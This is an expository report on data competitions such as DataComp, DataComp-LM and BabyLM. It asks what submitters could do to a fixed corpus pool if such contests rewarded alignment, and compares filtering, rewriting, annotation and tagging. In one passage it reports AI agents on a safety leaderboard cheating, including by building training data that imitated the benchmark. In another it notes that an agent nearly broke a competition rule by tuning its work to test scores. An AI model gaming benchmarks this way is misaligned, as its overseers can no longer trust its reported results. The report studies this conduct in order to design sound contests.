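# What submitters may do to a fixed corpus pool in data competitions aimed at alignment

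## What does a data competition hold fixed, and what may a submitter change?

A data competition is a machine learning contest in which every entrant trains the same model in the same way, and only the training data differs. The organisers publish a large collection of raw data, the training code and a set of tests. Entrants turn the raw data into a training set and run the code on it, and their score is how well the resulting model does on the tests. Most machine learning benchmarks instead fix the data and let researchers propose better models. The known data competitions reward capability, meaning accuracy on tasks such as answering questions or classifying images. The same format could instead reward alignment, meaning how reliably a model does what its developers and users intend and how rarely it helps with harm. It is less clear what entrants should then be allowed to do to the raw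 data.

### Pretraining and post-training

A language model is a program that predicts text in units called tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its developers train it by adjusting its internal numbers (its parameters) until it gives the actual next token in a passage a high probability. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model is trained on billions or trillions of tokens, mostly from the web. A pretrained model can continue a text, but it does not consistently answer questions or refuse requests. Developers train it to do so in post-training, a shorter stage that uses example conversations and judgements of which answers are better.

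Several groups now argue that safety should start earlier in training. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) argue that safety measures added after pretraining are brittle, because unsafe patterns are hard to remove once a model has learned them. *If It's Nice, Do It Twice* (2025) points to findings that even harmless further training can weaken the effects of safety training. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) argues that tendencies a model picks up during pretraining may be difficult to overwrite, because pretraining accounts for most of the computation and data.

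Finding out which change to the pretraining data works best requires controlled comparisons, and Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) explain in *DataComp-LM* why these are scarce. Researchers tend to compare training sets using models that also differ in architecture, computing power or hyperparameters (the settings of a training run, such as how fast the parameters change). If the model trained on set A beats the model trained on set B, the cause may be one of these other differences rather than the data. Their remedy was a competition with a fixed training procedure. Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023), in *DATACOMP*, had already built the same kind of contest for CLIP, a model that matches images to captions. As Ilharco (2023) explains in *Announcing DataComp*, participants propose training sets, while the code, hyperparameters and amount of computation stay fixed.

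### Notation

Write P for the pool, the fixed collection of raw documents from which every submitter starts. Write B for the budget, the number of tokens that the model trains on. The recipe is the fixed model architecture, tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens), hyperparameters and training code. A submitter chooses an operation *f*, which turns the pool into a training set *f*(P). The score of the entry is then

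*S*(*f*) = score of the model that the recipe produces from B tokens of *f*(P).

Everything on the right-hand side except *f* is the same for all entrants, which is the whole point. (Strictly, *f*(P) is a list and not a set, since repeats and order can matter.)

The training budget counts repeats. Gadre and colleagues give an example from the largest scale of DataComp, where the model sees 12.8 billion image-caption pairs. A submitter who keeps 6.4 billion pairs gets two passes over them, and one who keeps 3.2 billion gets four. A stricter filter therefore leaves the training run the same length and repeats the remaining data more often.

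A rule is a set F of permitted operations. F may contain only selections from the pool, or it may also allow outside data (DataComp and DataComp-LM each have both kinds of track). Widening F can never lower the best achievable score, because every entry that was allowed before is still allowed. It also makes a difference between two scores harder to interpret. If submitters may only select, two entries differ in which documents they kept and how often the model was trained on each one. If they may also write text, the gap could also come from how much new text each entry contains, who or what wrote it, and how well.

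### The operations, on one document

Take an invented forum post:

> Want a refund you aren't owed? Say the parcel never came. The shop can't check.

A submitter could do any of the following with it.

- Remove it. The post does not appear in *f*(P). Choosing which documents to keep, without changing their text, is also known as filtering.
- Repeat it, so that the model reads it two or more times.
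- Rewrite it. A new version takes the place of the old text: "Some buyers get refunds by claiming that a parcel never came. That is fraud, and the shop pays for it."
- Annotate it. The post stays word for word, and a comment follows: "This is advice to commit fraud. The shop or the courier bears the loss."
- Insert something else. The post stays as it is, and the submitter adds a whole document that derives from nothing in the pool, such as a story in which an AI assistant declines to help a customer report a delivered parcel as lost.
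- Tag it. A control token, here a marker that stands for "harmful", goes in front of the post. The model can learn which kind of text follows which marker, and whoever runs it later can use the markers to steer what it writes.
- Reorder it. The text is untouched, but the model meets the post in the last tenth of training and not in the first. A deliberate order of this kind is a curriculum. If the recipe shuffles the training set, reordering does nothing at all.

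Safety researchers have tried most of these. Maini and colleagues combine filtering, rephrasing and tagging with training on refusals. *Beyond Safe Data* proposes Safety Reflection Pretraining, a form of annotation that adds short reflections on safety to the pretraining text. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) concerns order.

The operations overlap more than the list suggests. A rewrite that quotes the whole original and then criticises it is effectively an annotation, while one that keeps only the topic is close to an insertion. Any rule that permits one operation and forbids the other must therefore specify how much of the original has to remain. At scale, rewriting, annotation and insertion also usually need a generator model, an outside model that writes the new text. Whether its work should count against the budget is a separate problem. Selection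 also needs outside help, since something has to decide which posts are harmful.

### What each operation costs

Suppose a model trains on 8 billion tokens, split into 8 million documents of 1,000 tokens each. If 5% of the pool is harmful by whatever definition the organisers adopt, a random draw contains about 400,000 harmful documents, or 0.4 billion tokens. The 5% is made up, but the amount of training data is realistic. At the smallest scale of DataComp-LM, submitters choose 8.2 billion tokens from a pool of 469 billion to train a model with 412 million parameters.

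A perfect filter removes the 0.4 billion harmful tokens, but the budget stays the same, so the submitter has to replace them with 0.4 billion other tokens. With a pool about 57 times the size of the budget, as in DataComp-LM, fresh harmless documents are easy to find. In DataComp, the pool is only as large as the budget. Here, a pool that size would leave 7.6 billion harmless tokens, and about 5% of them would have to be used twice in training. Real filters also make mistakes. One that removes every harmful document but wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones discards another 0.38 billion tokens, nearly as many as the harmful tokens it removes.

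A submitter who uses 1% of the budget for new documents inserts 80,000 documents, or 80 million tokens, which displace 80 million tokens of pool text. If the displaced text is a random sample, 4 million of its tokens are harmful, so the model also trains on slightly fewer harmful tokens.

Annotation adds more tokens than it seems to. Adding 128 tokens to 10% of the documents takes 800,000 × 128, or about 102 million tokens, which is more than the whole insertion above. (The exact figure is nearer 101 million, because some of the documents that drop out would have carried annotations.) Tagging adds far fewer tokens. One for each harmful document comes to 0.4 million, the length of 400 documents.

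| Operation | Tokens changed or added | Pool text that gives way | Harmful text left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove all harmful documents and refill | 400 million | 400 million, all harmful | none |
| Rewrite all harmful documents at equal length | 400 million | 400 million, all harmful | none, if the rewrites are good |
| Repeat 80,000 harmless documents once | 80 million | 80 million | 396 million |
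| Insert 80,000 new documents | 80 million | 80 million | 396 million |
| Add 128 tokens to one document in ten | 102 million | 102 million | 395 million |
| Tag every harmful document | 0.4 million | 0.4 million | about 400 million |
| Reorder | none | none | 400 million |

As the table shows, a submitter who filters also adds 0.4 billion tokens of harmless text, so a better score could come from the text removed or from the text that replaced it. The number of tokens an operation involves is also a poor guide to its effect. Tags take up 0.005% of the budget, yet if they work they change how the model treats 5% of its training text.

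### Why a safety aim is different

In a capability competition, harmful text is mostly a nuisance, and organisers can remove it before anyone starts. Gadre and colleagues ran automatic detectors over the image-text pairs downloaded for DataComp and discarded around 19% as unsafe for work. BabyLM is a yearly contest in training language models on a human-sized amount of text (at most 100 million words). Models trained on its supplied corpus could produce hate speech, so *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced a detoxified version.

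Thoroughly cleaning the pool before release would be a mistake for a safety competition. Safety interventions act on harmful text, so nobody can compare filtering, tagging and rewriting on a pool from which that text has already been removed. The organisers must still remove some material, such as illegal images, but the unfiltered web text of DataComp-LM is a better starting point for this purpose than a thoroughly cleaned pool.

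The desired result also differs. A capability score rises when the model knows more, but a safety intervention may aim to keep the model from knowing something, such as how to make a weapon, in which case a low test score is good. There is some reason to think that this works. *If It's Nice, Do It Twice* cites O'Brien and colleagues (2025), whose filtered models withstood adversarial fine-tuning (further training meant to bring the dangerous behaviour back) more than an order of magnitude better than post-training safety methods did. However, a model that has learned nothing also passes such a test, so a competition of this kind needs a minimum capability score as well as a safety score.

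Other interventions aim at a disposition, a tendency to behave in a certain way across situations. Pretraining data includes a great deal of discussion about AI, from fiction to technical papers on how AI systems cheat, and *Alignment Pretraining* investigates whether that discussion shapes how models behave. The harmful material here need not contain dangerous instructions, and could be a novel about a treacherous robot. Tagging aims instead to make the model respond to the marker, so its score depends on whether the organisers supply the marker at test time.

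Making every document safe may not be enough either. *Beyond Safe Data* describes MedSafetyWorld, an artificial test environment designed to make it easy for models to generalise from safe training data to unsafe behaviour. The paper reports that its reflections prevented this better than filtering or rewriting did. Because the environment was designed this way, the result is evidence that the problem can occur, but only weak evidence about how often it does on real web text. Still, it counts against any rule that treats removal as the default safety operation and everything else as an extra.

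The 53 tasks in DataComp-LM suit a model fresh from pretraining, but some safety tests do not. The attack success rate, a common safety measure, is the share of adversarial prompts that draw a harmful answer, so it means little for a model that does not yet answer prompts. The organisers would probably have to add a post-training stage to the recipe and hold it fixed too.

### Does an alignment data competition exist?

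No competition appears to fix a pool and a recipe and rank training sets by alignment. Searches of the web, research papers and the news on 4 December 2026 found none, though they were not exhaustive and could have missed a small or private contest. For now, the evidence on each operation has to come from capability competitions and separate safety studies.

The nearest thing to a data competition for alignment is a leaderboard for AI agents. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents compete to reduce ten failures, including deception, sycophancy (caving to a user's false belief) and compliance with jailbreaks. Each failure had a fixed target model, and each method got about 30 minutes of training on one processor. The score was the geometric mean, over three to five safety benchmarks, of the share of the gap to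 perfect performance that a method closed, so a method that left even one benchmark unimproved scored zero. The leaderboard excluded methods that clearly damaged general capability, whatever their safety score. A data competition could borrow much of this design. But the leaderboard covers post-training and has no common data pool, and the agents could change the training method along with the data, so a difference between two entries can't be attributed to the data. Chen and colleagues also excluded 2.4% of 1,601 agent runs for cheating. One form of cheating was building training data that imitated the benchmark, which human entrants would also be tempted to do.

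Some contests collect text meant to shape a model's values. Brazilek and Tidmarsh announced one on 31 March 2026, in *Make the future non-human beings deserve ($5k USD in prizes)*, for essays and stories about AI systems that protect animals and other sentient beings. A probe scores each text by how strongly it activates representations of compassion inside Llama 3.1 8B, an existing language model. The announcement describes no pool, budget or training run, so the contest scores the texts themselves, not a model trained on them. Contreras Malagón tried texts from the contest's generator on three finished AI systems and reported that the ones the probe ranked highest had the least effect on behaviour. This is one independent author's test, and it also involved no training, but it is a reason not to skip the training run. Compassion Aligned Machine Learning and Sentient Futures' *Selected Stories*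 contains six prize-winning entries from a related writing competition.

Other contests involve either training data or alignment, but not both. NeurIPS (2026), a large machine learning conference, announced 16 competitions in July. None of their titles mentions alignment training data, though the Steerability Challenge comes closest. An earlier contest on the NeurIPS site fixes a pool and a model and lets entrants curate the data, but it scores accuracy on visual reasoning questions. *DATE-LM* (2025) includes detecting toxic and biased training data among its tasks, but it ranks methods for tracing a model's behaviour back to its training examples. Hilton, Christiano and Wu (2026), in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, offer at least 100,000 dollars for algorithms that estimate the average output of a random neural network, which involves no training data. The AI Alignment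 Foundation's *AI Alignment Hackathon*, scheduled for 7 to 12 December 2026, lists five tracks, from multi-agent systems to "neglected approaches", and none of them is pretraining data.

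## What do the DataComp and DataComp-LM rules allow?

DataComp and DataComp-LM each have a "filtering" track, but the two tracks allow different things. In DataComp, a submitter to this track may only delete or repeat image-caption pairs from the pool. DataComp-LM also lets submitters re-extract the text from the original web pages and have a language model paraphrase it. Each competition has a second track that allows outside data. The organisers wrote both sets of rules with model capability in mind, and some safety interventions fit them much better than others.

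### A submission is a list of identifiers

Gadre and colleagues supply their pool, CommonPool, in four sizes, from 12.8 million to 12.8 billion image-caption pairs. An entrant in the filtering track picks a size and submits a list of identifiers, one for each chosen pair. The competition's software looks up the pairs and trains CLIP on them. Because a submission contains only identifiers, it cannot include an edited caption, a tag or a new document. The file format enforces the rules, so nobody has to judge whether an entrant has followed them.

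The list may contain duplicates. If identifier *i* occurs *n*ᵢ times and the training run draws from the list at random, then over a budget of B pairs the model sees pair *i* about

B · *n*ᵢ / Σⱼ *n*ⱼ

times. Take the smallest scale, where B is 12.8 million, and a list with 4 million pairs once each and another 0.8 million pairs three times each. The list has 6.4 million entries, so the model sees each ordinary pair about twice and each tripled pair about six times. A submission to this track is therefore a set of weights on the pool, with deletion as the weight zero.

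Heavy repetition can badly hurt CLIP training. The model learns to match each image in a batch to its own caption and not to the other captions in the batch. If a batch contains two copies of a pair, each copy's caption counts as a wrong answer for the other copy's image, even though it describes that image correctly. Gadre and colleagues tried to balance the 128-million-pair pool so that each of 1,203 kinds of object appeared equally often, which meant repeating rare objects many times. Accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of naming the object in a photo, fell from 17.6% to 3.8%. They suspect that the copies caused the drop. A language model that predicts the next token does not contrast documents in this way, so this failure should not carry over to a text competition, though repetition could still do harm in other ways.

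Submitters may not change the training procedure, run code on the test images, or examine a model's predictions on the tests. But they may use the names of the test categories and the training sets that come with the tests. For instance, ImageNet has a class called "triceratops", so a filter may look for captions with that word.

A safety competition could copy this rule by publishing its categories of harm and keeping its test prompts secret. Submitters would then know to look for fraud advice, for example, but not which fraud questions the test includes. It would be a mistake to copy DataComp's rule that encourages submitters to publish their lists and code but does not require it, because if the list behind a safe model stays private, nobody else can find out what its author removed.

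### Outside judgement in the filtering track

No outside data enters the training set in this track, but the best filters depend on outside data all the same. At the largest scale, the top baseline keeps a pair only if it passes two tests:

- An existing CLIP model from OpenAI converts the image and the caption into vectors, and the similarity of the two must be in the top 30% of the pool.
- The image must belong to one of the clusters that lie nearest to some ImageNet training image. (The method sorts the pool's images into 100,000 clusters.)

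About 1.4 billion of the 12.8 billion pairs remain after filtering. A model trained on them scores 79.2% on ImageNet and averages 66.3% over 38 tasks, compared with 72.3% and 62.1% for a model trained on the whole pool.

OpenAI trained that CLIP model on 400 million pairs that it has never released. Those pairs affect which data is kept, although the new model never trains on them. The same rule would allow a harm classifier trained on a company's private labels. Two safety entries could then differ mainly in who had access to the better classifier, which is fine for finding the best training set but makes it harder to identify the best method.

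### Bringing your own data

DataComp's second track, Bring Your Own Data (BYOD), keeps the training procedure fixed but allows outside data. Submitters may combine the pool with existing datasets, assemble their own, or not use the pool at all, as long as they exclude test images. They may also use any size of CommonPool. Someone competing at the smallest scale, with a budget of 12.8 million pairs, could select them from the largest pool's 12.8 billion.

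This track has its own safety rule, under which the organisers ask submitters to document steps such as face blurring and reserve the right to run their own safety checks on submitted data and disqualify entries that fail. The rule covers the images and captions, not the trained model's behaviour.

For their BYOD baselines, Gadre and colleagues combined the pool with four outside datasets that together hold about 109 million pairs, less than 1% of the pool's size.

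| Training set | ImageNet | Average over 38 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Whole pool | 72.3% | 62.1% |
| Top 30% by CLIP similarity | 76.4% | 65.0% |
| Top 30%, plus the outside data | 76.6% | 65.9% |
| Top 30%, plus six copies of the outside data | 77.6% | 64.9% |
| Both filters, no outside data | 79.2% | 66.3% |

The best entry comes from the stricter track. Extra permissions still can't lower the best achievable score, because a BYOD submitter could have handed in the winning filtered set, but the BYOD baselines started from the weaker filter. Adding outside data to that filter's output raised ImageNet accuracy by 0.2 points, or by 1.2 points with six copies of the data. With six copies, though, the average was a point lower than with one, and marginally below the filter alone. These baselines don't include a run that adds outside data to the best filtered set, so whether that would improve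 it is an open question. At the next scale down, with 1.28 billion pairs, the best BYOD figures were slightly ahead, at 63.5% against 63.1% on ImageNet and 54.9% against 53.7% on the average.

Gadre and colleagues also compared the tracks on a test more closely related to safety. They had the best model from each track choose labels for photographs of faces. Some labels combined race and gender, and others were "thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person". On one face dataset, the filtering model chose a crime label for 7.4% of Southeast Asian faces and 4.4% of Black faces, while the BYOD model did so for 35.3% and 18.4%. For white faces, the BYOD model's rate was lower, at 16.8% compared with 24.3% for the filtering model.

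The two models score 79.2% and 77.6% on ImageNet, but one is nearly five times as likely as the other to label a Southeast Asian face as criminal. The unblurred faces in the outside datasets may have contributed to this difference, but the models also came from different filters, so the cause is unclear. An organiser who admits outside data would have to measure such differences separately, because ImageNet accuracy doesn't reveal them.

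### Rewriting captions needed the open track

Web captions are often useless. Gadre and colleagues, for example, show a photo of a bicycle captioned "IMG_2187.jpg". DataComp's filtering track doesn't let submitters replace such captions with better ones from a captioning model, even for images in the pool, because a submission is a list of identifiers and can't include new text. Anyone who wants to test caption rewriting therefore has to enter the track for outside data, even if they want no other outside data.

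In *Improving Multimodal Datasets with Image Captioning*, Nguyen, Gadre and colleagues (2023) generated captions for images in the 128-million-pair pool and mixed them with the original captions. Their best mixture beat the best DataComp filter by about 2 points on ImageNet and 4 points on average across 38 tasks. With ten times as much data, they found limits to how much generated captions could help.

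Yokoo, Zhu and colleagues (2023) entered both DataComp tracks. In *Leveraging Image-Text Similarity and Caption Modification for the DataComp Challenge*, they reported improvements of 6.6% over the organisers' baseline in the filtering track and 48.5% over the baseline in the BYOD track. The BYOD entry used external datasets as well as rewritten captions, and the two percentages refer to different baselines, so the difference between them doesn't measure how much the new captions contributed.

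The organisers' own runs include a less favourable result from adding LAION-COCO, a collection of 600 million images with machine-written captions. At the 1.28-billion scale, a model trained on the top 30% of the pool scored 57.8% on ImageNet and 46.6% on retrieval tasks, which require finding the right caption for an image or the right image for a caption. Adding LAION-COCO to the training set lowered ImageNet accuracy to 52.2% and raised the retrieval score to 49.8%. This addition, too, changed the images as well as the captions.

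A test that isolates the effect of rewriting would keep the same images at the same frequencies and change only the words. The BYOD rules permit such a test but don't require it, and a competitor who wants the highest score has good reason to change several things at once.

### DataComp-LM's filtering track permits rewriting

In the filtering track of DataComp-LM, Li and colleagues provide a pool for each scale and exclude external documents, much like in DataComp's track. But submitters may apply a processing pipeline that can output text found nowhere in the pool, so the track covers rewriting as well as filtering, as this report uses those terms.

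Submitters may choose how to extract text from the web pages in the pool. Each page arrives as HTML code, with menus and advertisements mixed in with the article. The organisers ran one program over all of these pages to get plain text, but submitters may go back to the HTML and use another. In the organisers' experiments, two extraction programs each beat the ready-made text from Common Crawl, the web archive behind the pool, by at least 2.5 points on the competition's core score, an average over 22 tasks. For safety work, re-extraction would let submitters remove part of a document instead of deleting all of it. They could, for example, keep a news article and drop the abusive comments underneath it.

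Submitters may also use models trained on outside data to judge or paraphrase documents. The choice of judging model matters. In the organisers' baselines with 7-billion-parameter models, changing the details of the quality filter raised accuracy on MMLU (a multiple-choice exam across many subjects) from 35% to 44%. Paraphrasing gives the outside model more influence, because it writes the text that the new model will train on.

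The rules also forbid using paraphrasing to bring in external data. Language models memorise some of their training data, so without this clause a submitter could ask a model to "paraphrase" a page of spam and get back a page of a textbook. The textbook page would technically derive from a pool document.

A rough understanding of this clause may be enough for capability work, where a paraphrase is supposed to keep the content and improve the wording, but a safety rewrite usually has to change the content. For example, the safer version of the earlier forum post, which explained how to get a refund by claiming that a parcel never came, ended with "That is fraud, and the shop pays for it." The generator model added that sentence, and nothing in the original corresponds to it. On a strict reading, the sentence is external data, and the clause bars almost every safety rewrite worth testing. A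 loose reading would let a submitter attach a page of ethical commentary to every post in the pool.

The clause therefore needs more precise wording before anyone uses it in an alignment competition. Organisers could limit how much longer a rewrite may be than its source, or require every submitter to use the same generator model and instructions. Neither rule would be hard to check, though a length limit alone would still let submitters replace a short original with memorised text of the same length.

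### The mixing track and the common rules

DataComp-LM's mixing track allows any freely available source. Li and colleagues give StackExchange, Wikipedia and a submitter's own web crawl as examples. Submitters can also add whole synthetic documents, such as stories about a trustworthy AI assistant, if they make them available. This is stricter than DataComp's rule, which encourages BYOD submitters to release their data but doesn't require it.

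The requirement makes results reproducible, but it would be a problem for some safety submissions. For example, annotated instructions for making a weapon should not be put on a public website, even if the annotations are excellent. An alignment competition might have to accept such data privately and have a trusted party do the checking.

In both tracks, submitters must use the supplied tokenizer and a script that shuffles the whole training set, and they may not change the training or evaluation code. Because the tokenizer is fixed, submitters can't add tokens to the vocabulary, so a tag has to consist of ordinary text. The shuffle undoes any document order that a submitter has chosen.

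The table below applies the four sets of rules to the operations on the forum post. "Unclear" marks cases that the rules leave to interpretation.

| Operation | DataComp filtering | DataComp BYOD | DataComp-LM filtering | DataComp-LM mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Repeat | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Rewrite | no | yes | yes, by paraphrase | yes |
| Annotate | no | yes | unclear | yes |
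| Insert new documents | no | yes | no | yes |
| Tag | no | in the caption | unclear | as ordinary text |
| Reorder | no | no | no | no |

Annotation is unclear in the third column because an annotated post keeps every word of the original and adds new ones, so it is more faithful than a paraphrase but also more dependent on the generator. None of these tracks permits rewriting while barring everything beyond it. DataComp allows either reweighting the pool or using any data at all, and the limit in DataComp-LM's filtering track depends on a judge. The tracks also don't count the paraphrasing model's training data against submitters, an issue that BabyLM's word limit makes harder to avoid.

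### Why the organisers fix the pool

DataComp-LM makes everyone in the filtering track start from the same documents, partly for fairness. The size and quality of the starting collection affect how much processing it needs and how good the result is, so a submitter with a better collection could win with a worse method.

Their other reason is that they want methods that would still work for the largest models, and the size of the pool limits how strictly a method can filter. If submitters at the smallest scale, who need about 8 billion tokens, could choose them from the largest pool, which has about 16 trillion, they could keep only about 0.05% of the data. Such a filter might produce a very good small dataset, but it wouldn't leave enough data to train a large model. Applied to the entire DataComp-LM corpus of 240 trillion tokens, it would yield about 125 billion tokens, less than half of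 what the competition's largest scale needs and far short of the trillions used to train a modern model.

To prevent this, Li and colleagues give each scale its own pool, a random subset of the corpus with about 57 times as many tokens as the budget. At every scale, filling the budget once therefore requires keeping about one token in 57.

The fairness argument applies to alignment with little change. If one submitter's pool contains 5% harmful text and another's contains 1%, their models will differ even if neither submitter changes the data.

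The argument about scale is weaker for removing documents, because a filter that drops the worst 5% of a pool leaves plenty of text at any size. It matters more for collecting rare documents. Suppose a submitter wants existing stories about well-behaved AI systems, each used once, to make up 1% of the budget. If the pool is 57 times the budget, these stories must make up at least 0.018% of the pool. With that share or more, the same method works at each of DataComp-LM's scales. If the stories are rarer, the submitter has to repeat them or write new ones, and a submission with new ones can't enter the filtering track.

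### The pool is already a choice

The organisers decide what the pool contains before any submitter starts, and those of the three competitions chose differently. DataComp's organisers cleaned their pool thoroughly. They used a program called Detoxify to score every caption on seven measures, including insult, threat and sexual content, and discarded any pair whose caption scored above 0.1 on any of them. They removed explicit images with a separate classifier. The competition's download software also blurs every face it detects, which made little difference to accuracy in the organisers' tests.

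The organisers chose the threshold of 0.1 after inspecting samples by hand, because a lower setting caught too many harmless captions. On a sample of a million captions, a threshold of 0.01 would have flagged 35% as insults, compared with 1.4% at 0.1. The organisers also found that some unsafe captions still got through, and that the program handled innuendo, acronyms and languages other than English poorly.

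In a safety competition, as noted earlier, such cleaning would leave little to compare. Write *c* for the organisers' cleaning. Submitters then receive *c*(P) and produce *f*(*c*(P)). Suppose that one submitter deletes all toxic documents, another rewrites them and a third tags them. If the cleaning was perfect, there are no toxic documents to work on, and

*f*₁(*c*(P)) = *f*₂(*c*(P)) = *f*₃(*c*(P)) = *c*(P).

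All three submitters train on the same data and get the same score, apart from random variation between runs.

Cleaning misses some toxic text, and what remains will be heavy on innuendo and on languages that the detector handles badly. A competition on such a pool would compare methods on this unrepresentative sample, so the ranking might not hold for ordinary toxic text. Submitters also can't put the missing pairs back. Gadre and colleagues say that, for safety reasons, they don't distribute the raw data or the addresses of images that their checks flagged.

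DataComp-LM, by contrast, provides unfiltered text from Common Crawl up to the end of 2022, some 200 billion documents, with no special treatment of sensitive content. The organisers also left in passages that overlap with the tests. They supply tools to find these passages and ask each submitter for a report on them, whereas DataComp's organisers searched for near-copies of test images themselves and removed them (about 3% of the images they had downloaded). Because DataComp-LM's pool is unfiltered, everyone who downloads it receives a large amount of unpleasant text.

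BabyLM moved towards having organisers rather than submitters handle toxic text when it adopted a detoxified corpus for its 2026 edition. This is sensible for a competition about learning language efficiently, but anyone who wants to use BabyLM to compare ways of handling toxic text now needs the older corpus. If a 2026 model produces less hate speech than a 2025 one, the cause may be the organisers' changes to the corpus rather than the submitter's work.

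### A fixed pool can shrink

DataComp's pool also changes without any decision by the organisers. They distribute captions and the web addresses of images, because an archive of the images would be too large. Participants download the images themselves, and some addresses stop working. The organisers publish a digital fingerprint of each image, which participants can use to detect a replaced image but not to recover a missing one. People can also ask for their images to be removed from the pool.

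Kang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?*, ran into this problem at DataComp's smallest scale. They recovered 8.77 million of the 12.8 million pairs, or 68.5%. The training budget stayed at 12.8 million pairs, so training on everything they recovered took about one and a half passes over the data, compared with one pass in the original run.

The experiments tested whether AI coding agents, language models that write and run programs at a terminal, can do the work of a data curator. An agent inspected the pool, wrote a selection program and submitted the resulting training set. The test system trained the fixed model on that set and returned its scores, and the agent revised its program and tried again. Each session lasted ten rounds, and the best result counted.

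In the DataComp experiment, the agent (Claude Code with Opus 4.7) averaged 0.166 over the 38 tasks. Training on all the surviving pairs gave 0.134, and the best DataComp baseline that the researchers reran, which kept the top 30% of pairs by CLIP similarity, gave 0.147.

The agent had an advantage over that baseline because it saw its test scores after each round and kept the best of ten. This comes close to breaking DataComp's rule against examining a model's predictions on the tests. Luck alone is unlikely to explain the agent's lead of 0.019, since repeated runs of the baseline varied by about 0.003 and taking the best of ten equally good runs would typically add only about 0.005. It is harder to rule out that the agent gained by adapting the selection program to these particular tests.

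The agent outscored the 30% filter in this study, but it scored below the 0.173 that Gadre and colleagues reported in 2023 for the same filter at the same scale. Training on the whole pool gave about the same score in both studies (0.132 then, 0.134 now), while the filter's score fell by 0.026, which is more than the agent's lead over it. One possible reason for the drop is that 30% of the surviving pool is 2.6 million pairs rather than 3.8 million, so the model trained on each pair nearly five times instead of a little over three. The missing images may also not be a random sample of the pool, and other details of the two set-ups could differ. No experiment separates these explanations.

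Kang and colleagues did most of their work on a different task, choosing 10,000 examples from a set of 665,000 to fine-tune a model that answers questions about images. On average, random selection scored 31.9, the best of the published selection methods they compared (LESS) scored 33.6, and Claude Code scored 33.7. On their own, agents mostly adjusted what they had already tried, such as by taking a few more examples from one source. Only 27% of Claude Code's attempts used a new kind of method. When the researchers required it to adapt a published method in every round, that share rose to 67%, and the best score rose from 34.0 to 34.9.

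Agents could also rewrite the examples with an outside model. After ten rounds, an agent rewriting with Qwen3.5-9B reached 34.1, while one rewriting with Gemma3-4B reached 32.8, barely above the 32.6 from a fixed rewriting template. The pool, training recipe and number of examples were the same, so most of a rewriting entry's gain could depend on which model its author uses to rewrite.

A text competition can avoid dead links by distributing the documents themselves, as DataComp-LM does. Its text takes up 370 terabytes after compression, so a safety competition would probably distribute a much smaller pool. If the organisers have to withdraw some documents, they can publish a new version of the pool and rerun the baselines on it, so that new entries are compared with baselines from the same pool.

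## How should generated text and outside models be counted against the budget?

DataComp-LM doesn't count the text a paraphrasing model was trained on. BabyLM has more reason to count it, because the contest tests how well a model can learn from about as much language as a child hears, and a helper model trained on much of the web could defeat that purpose. The organisers have changed the rules on generated text and outside models in every edition since the first, usually because of something entrants did or asked. Unlike the DataComp contests, BabyLM also lets entrants change the model's architecture and training method, so a high score may have little to do with the data.

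### Four quantities a rule can count

Suppose a submitter collects 60 million words of children's books and has an outside model write another 40 million. The outside model learned from 2 trillion words. The submitter's own model then reads the whole collection ten times. A rule could count any of the following:

- Distinct words, whoever wrote them. Here there are 100 million.
- Exposure, meaning all the words the model reads, repeats included. Here it is 1 billion.
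- The generator's training data, here 2 trillion words.
- The generator's compute, meaning the arithmetic operations it performs while reading its instructions and writing the text.

DataComp-LM's budget B is a fixed amount of exposure, meaning the total text a model trains on, counting repeats. BabyLM's 100 million words is a limit on distinct text, and the contest had no limit on exposure before 2025. The hypothetical submitter would stay within both of BabyLM's current limits, but would be 20,000 times over the limit on distinct text if the generator's training data counted.

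### 2023: generated text from a closed system

For the first edition, *Call for Papers* (Warstadt, Choshen and colleagues, 2023) set up two tracks with a supplied corpus, Strict (about 100 million words) and Strict-Small (about 10 million). Entrants in these tracks could not use pretrained models for anything, including writing extra text. A third track, Loose, let entrants choose their own 100 million words and add unlimited generated text, provided the model that wrote it had also been trained within the limit.

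A generator that has learned only from the counted words can't add facts from outside them. If it learns from the pool P alone, everything it writes depends only on P, the training code and some random numbers, so the training set is still a function *f*(P) however many words the generator produces.

The organisers at first also barred taggers, parsers and other software trained on outside text. Entrants asked about this so often that the organisers relaxed the rule for the Loose track in April 2023 (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2023, *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*). Entrants could then train a parser on outside annotated sentences, as long as those sentences and the main corpus together stayed under 100 million words. The organisers had decided that creativity and discovery mattered more in this track.

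The budget limited distinct words but not repetition, and the strongest entrants used this loophole. The winner of both Strict tracks made more than 450 passes over the Strict corpus and more than 2,000 over the small one. In the Strict track, it trained on about 44 billion words, counting repeats, from a corpus of 98 million. The model scored 0.74 on the organisers' weighted average, compared with 0.60 for the best baseline, which had made 20 passes, and 0.71 for Llama 2, a model with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens of training data. The organisers give much of the credit to the winner's architecture, so repetition can't explain the whole gap. But they also note that the winner trained on about as many samples as BERT, an older model whose corpus was some 30 times larger. Hundreds of passes are unrealistic for a child and unaffordable for most university groups, and the organisers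 suggested rewarding efficient use of compute in future.

The winner of BabyLM's Loose track spliced passages from different contexts of a 100-million-word corpus into new training samples. It did this 40 times over, producing as many samples as a corpus of 4 billion words would. This worked better than 40 ordinary passes over the same text. The samples could be counted as 100 million words or 4 billion, depending on whether rearranged sentences count as new text. BabyLM counted the 100 million source words against the budget.

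### 2024: any 100 million words

In the next edition, Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2024), in *[Call for Papers] The 2nd BabyLM Challenge*, let all entrants build their own datasets, because with a fixed corpus nobody could study how data quality affects results. They kept the limit on distinct words and dropped the Loose track.

Their rules on outside models are hard to reconcile. If an entrant uses a helper model to rank or augment text, that model's training data counts towards the 100 million words. But entrants may also produce the 100 million words "in any legal way", including with a model, on the grounds that a text that helps a model learn is interesting wherever it comes from. The organisers require a closed system only for text beyond the first 100 million words. Taken literally, the rules would count an outside model's training data if it sorted the sentences in a corpus,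 but not if it wrote the entire corpus.

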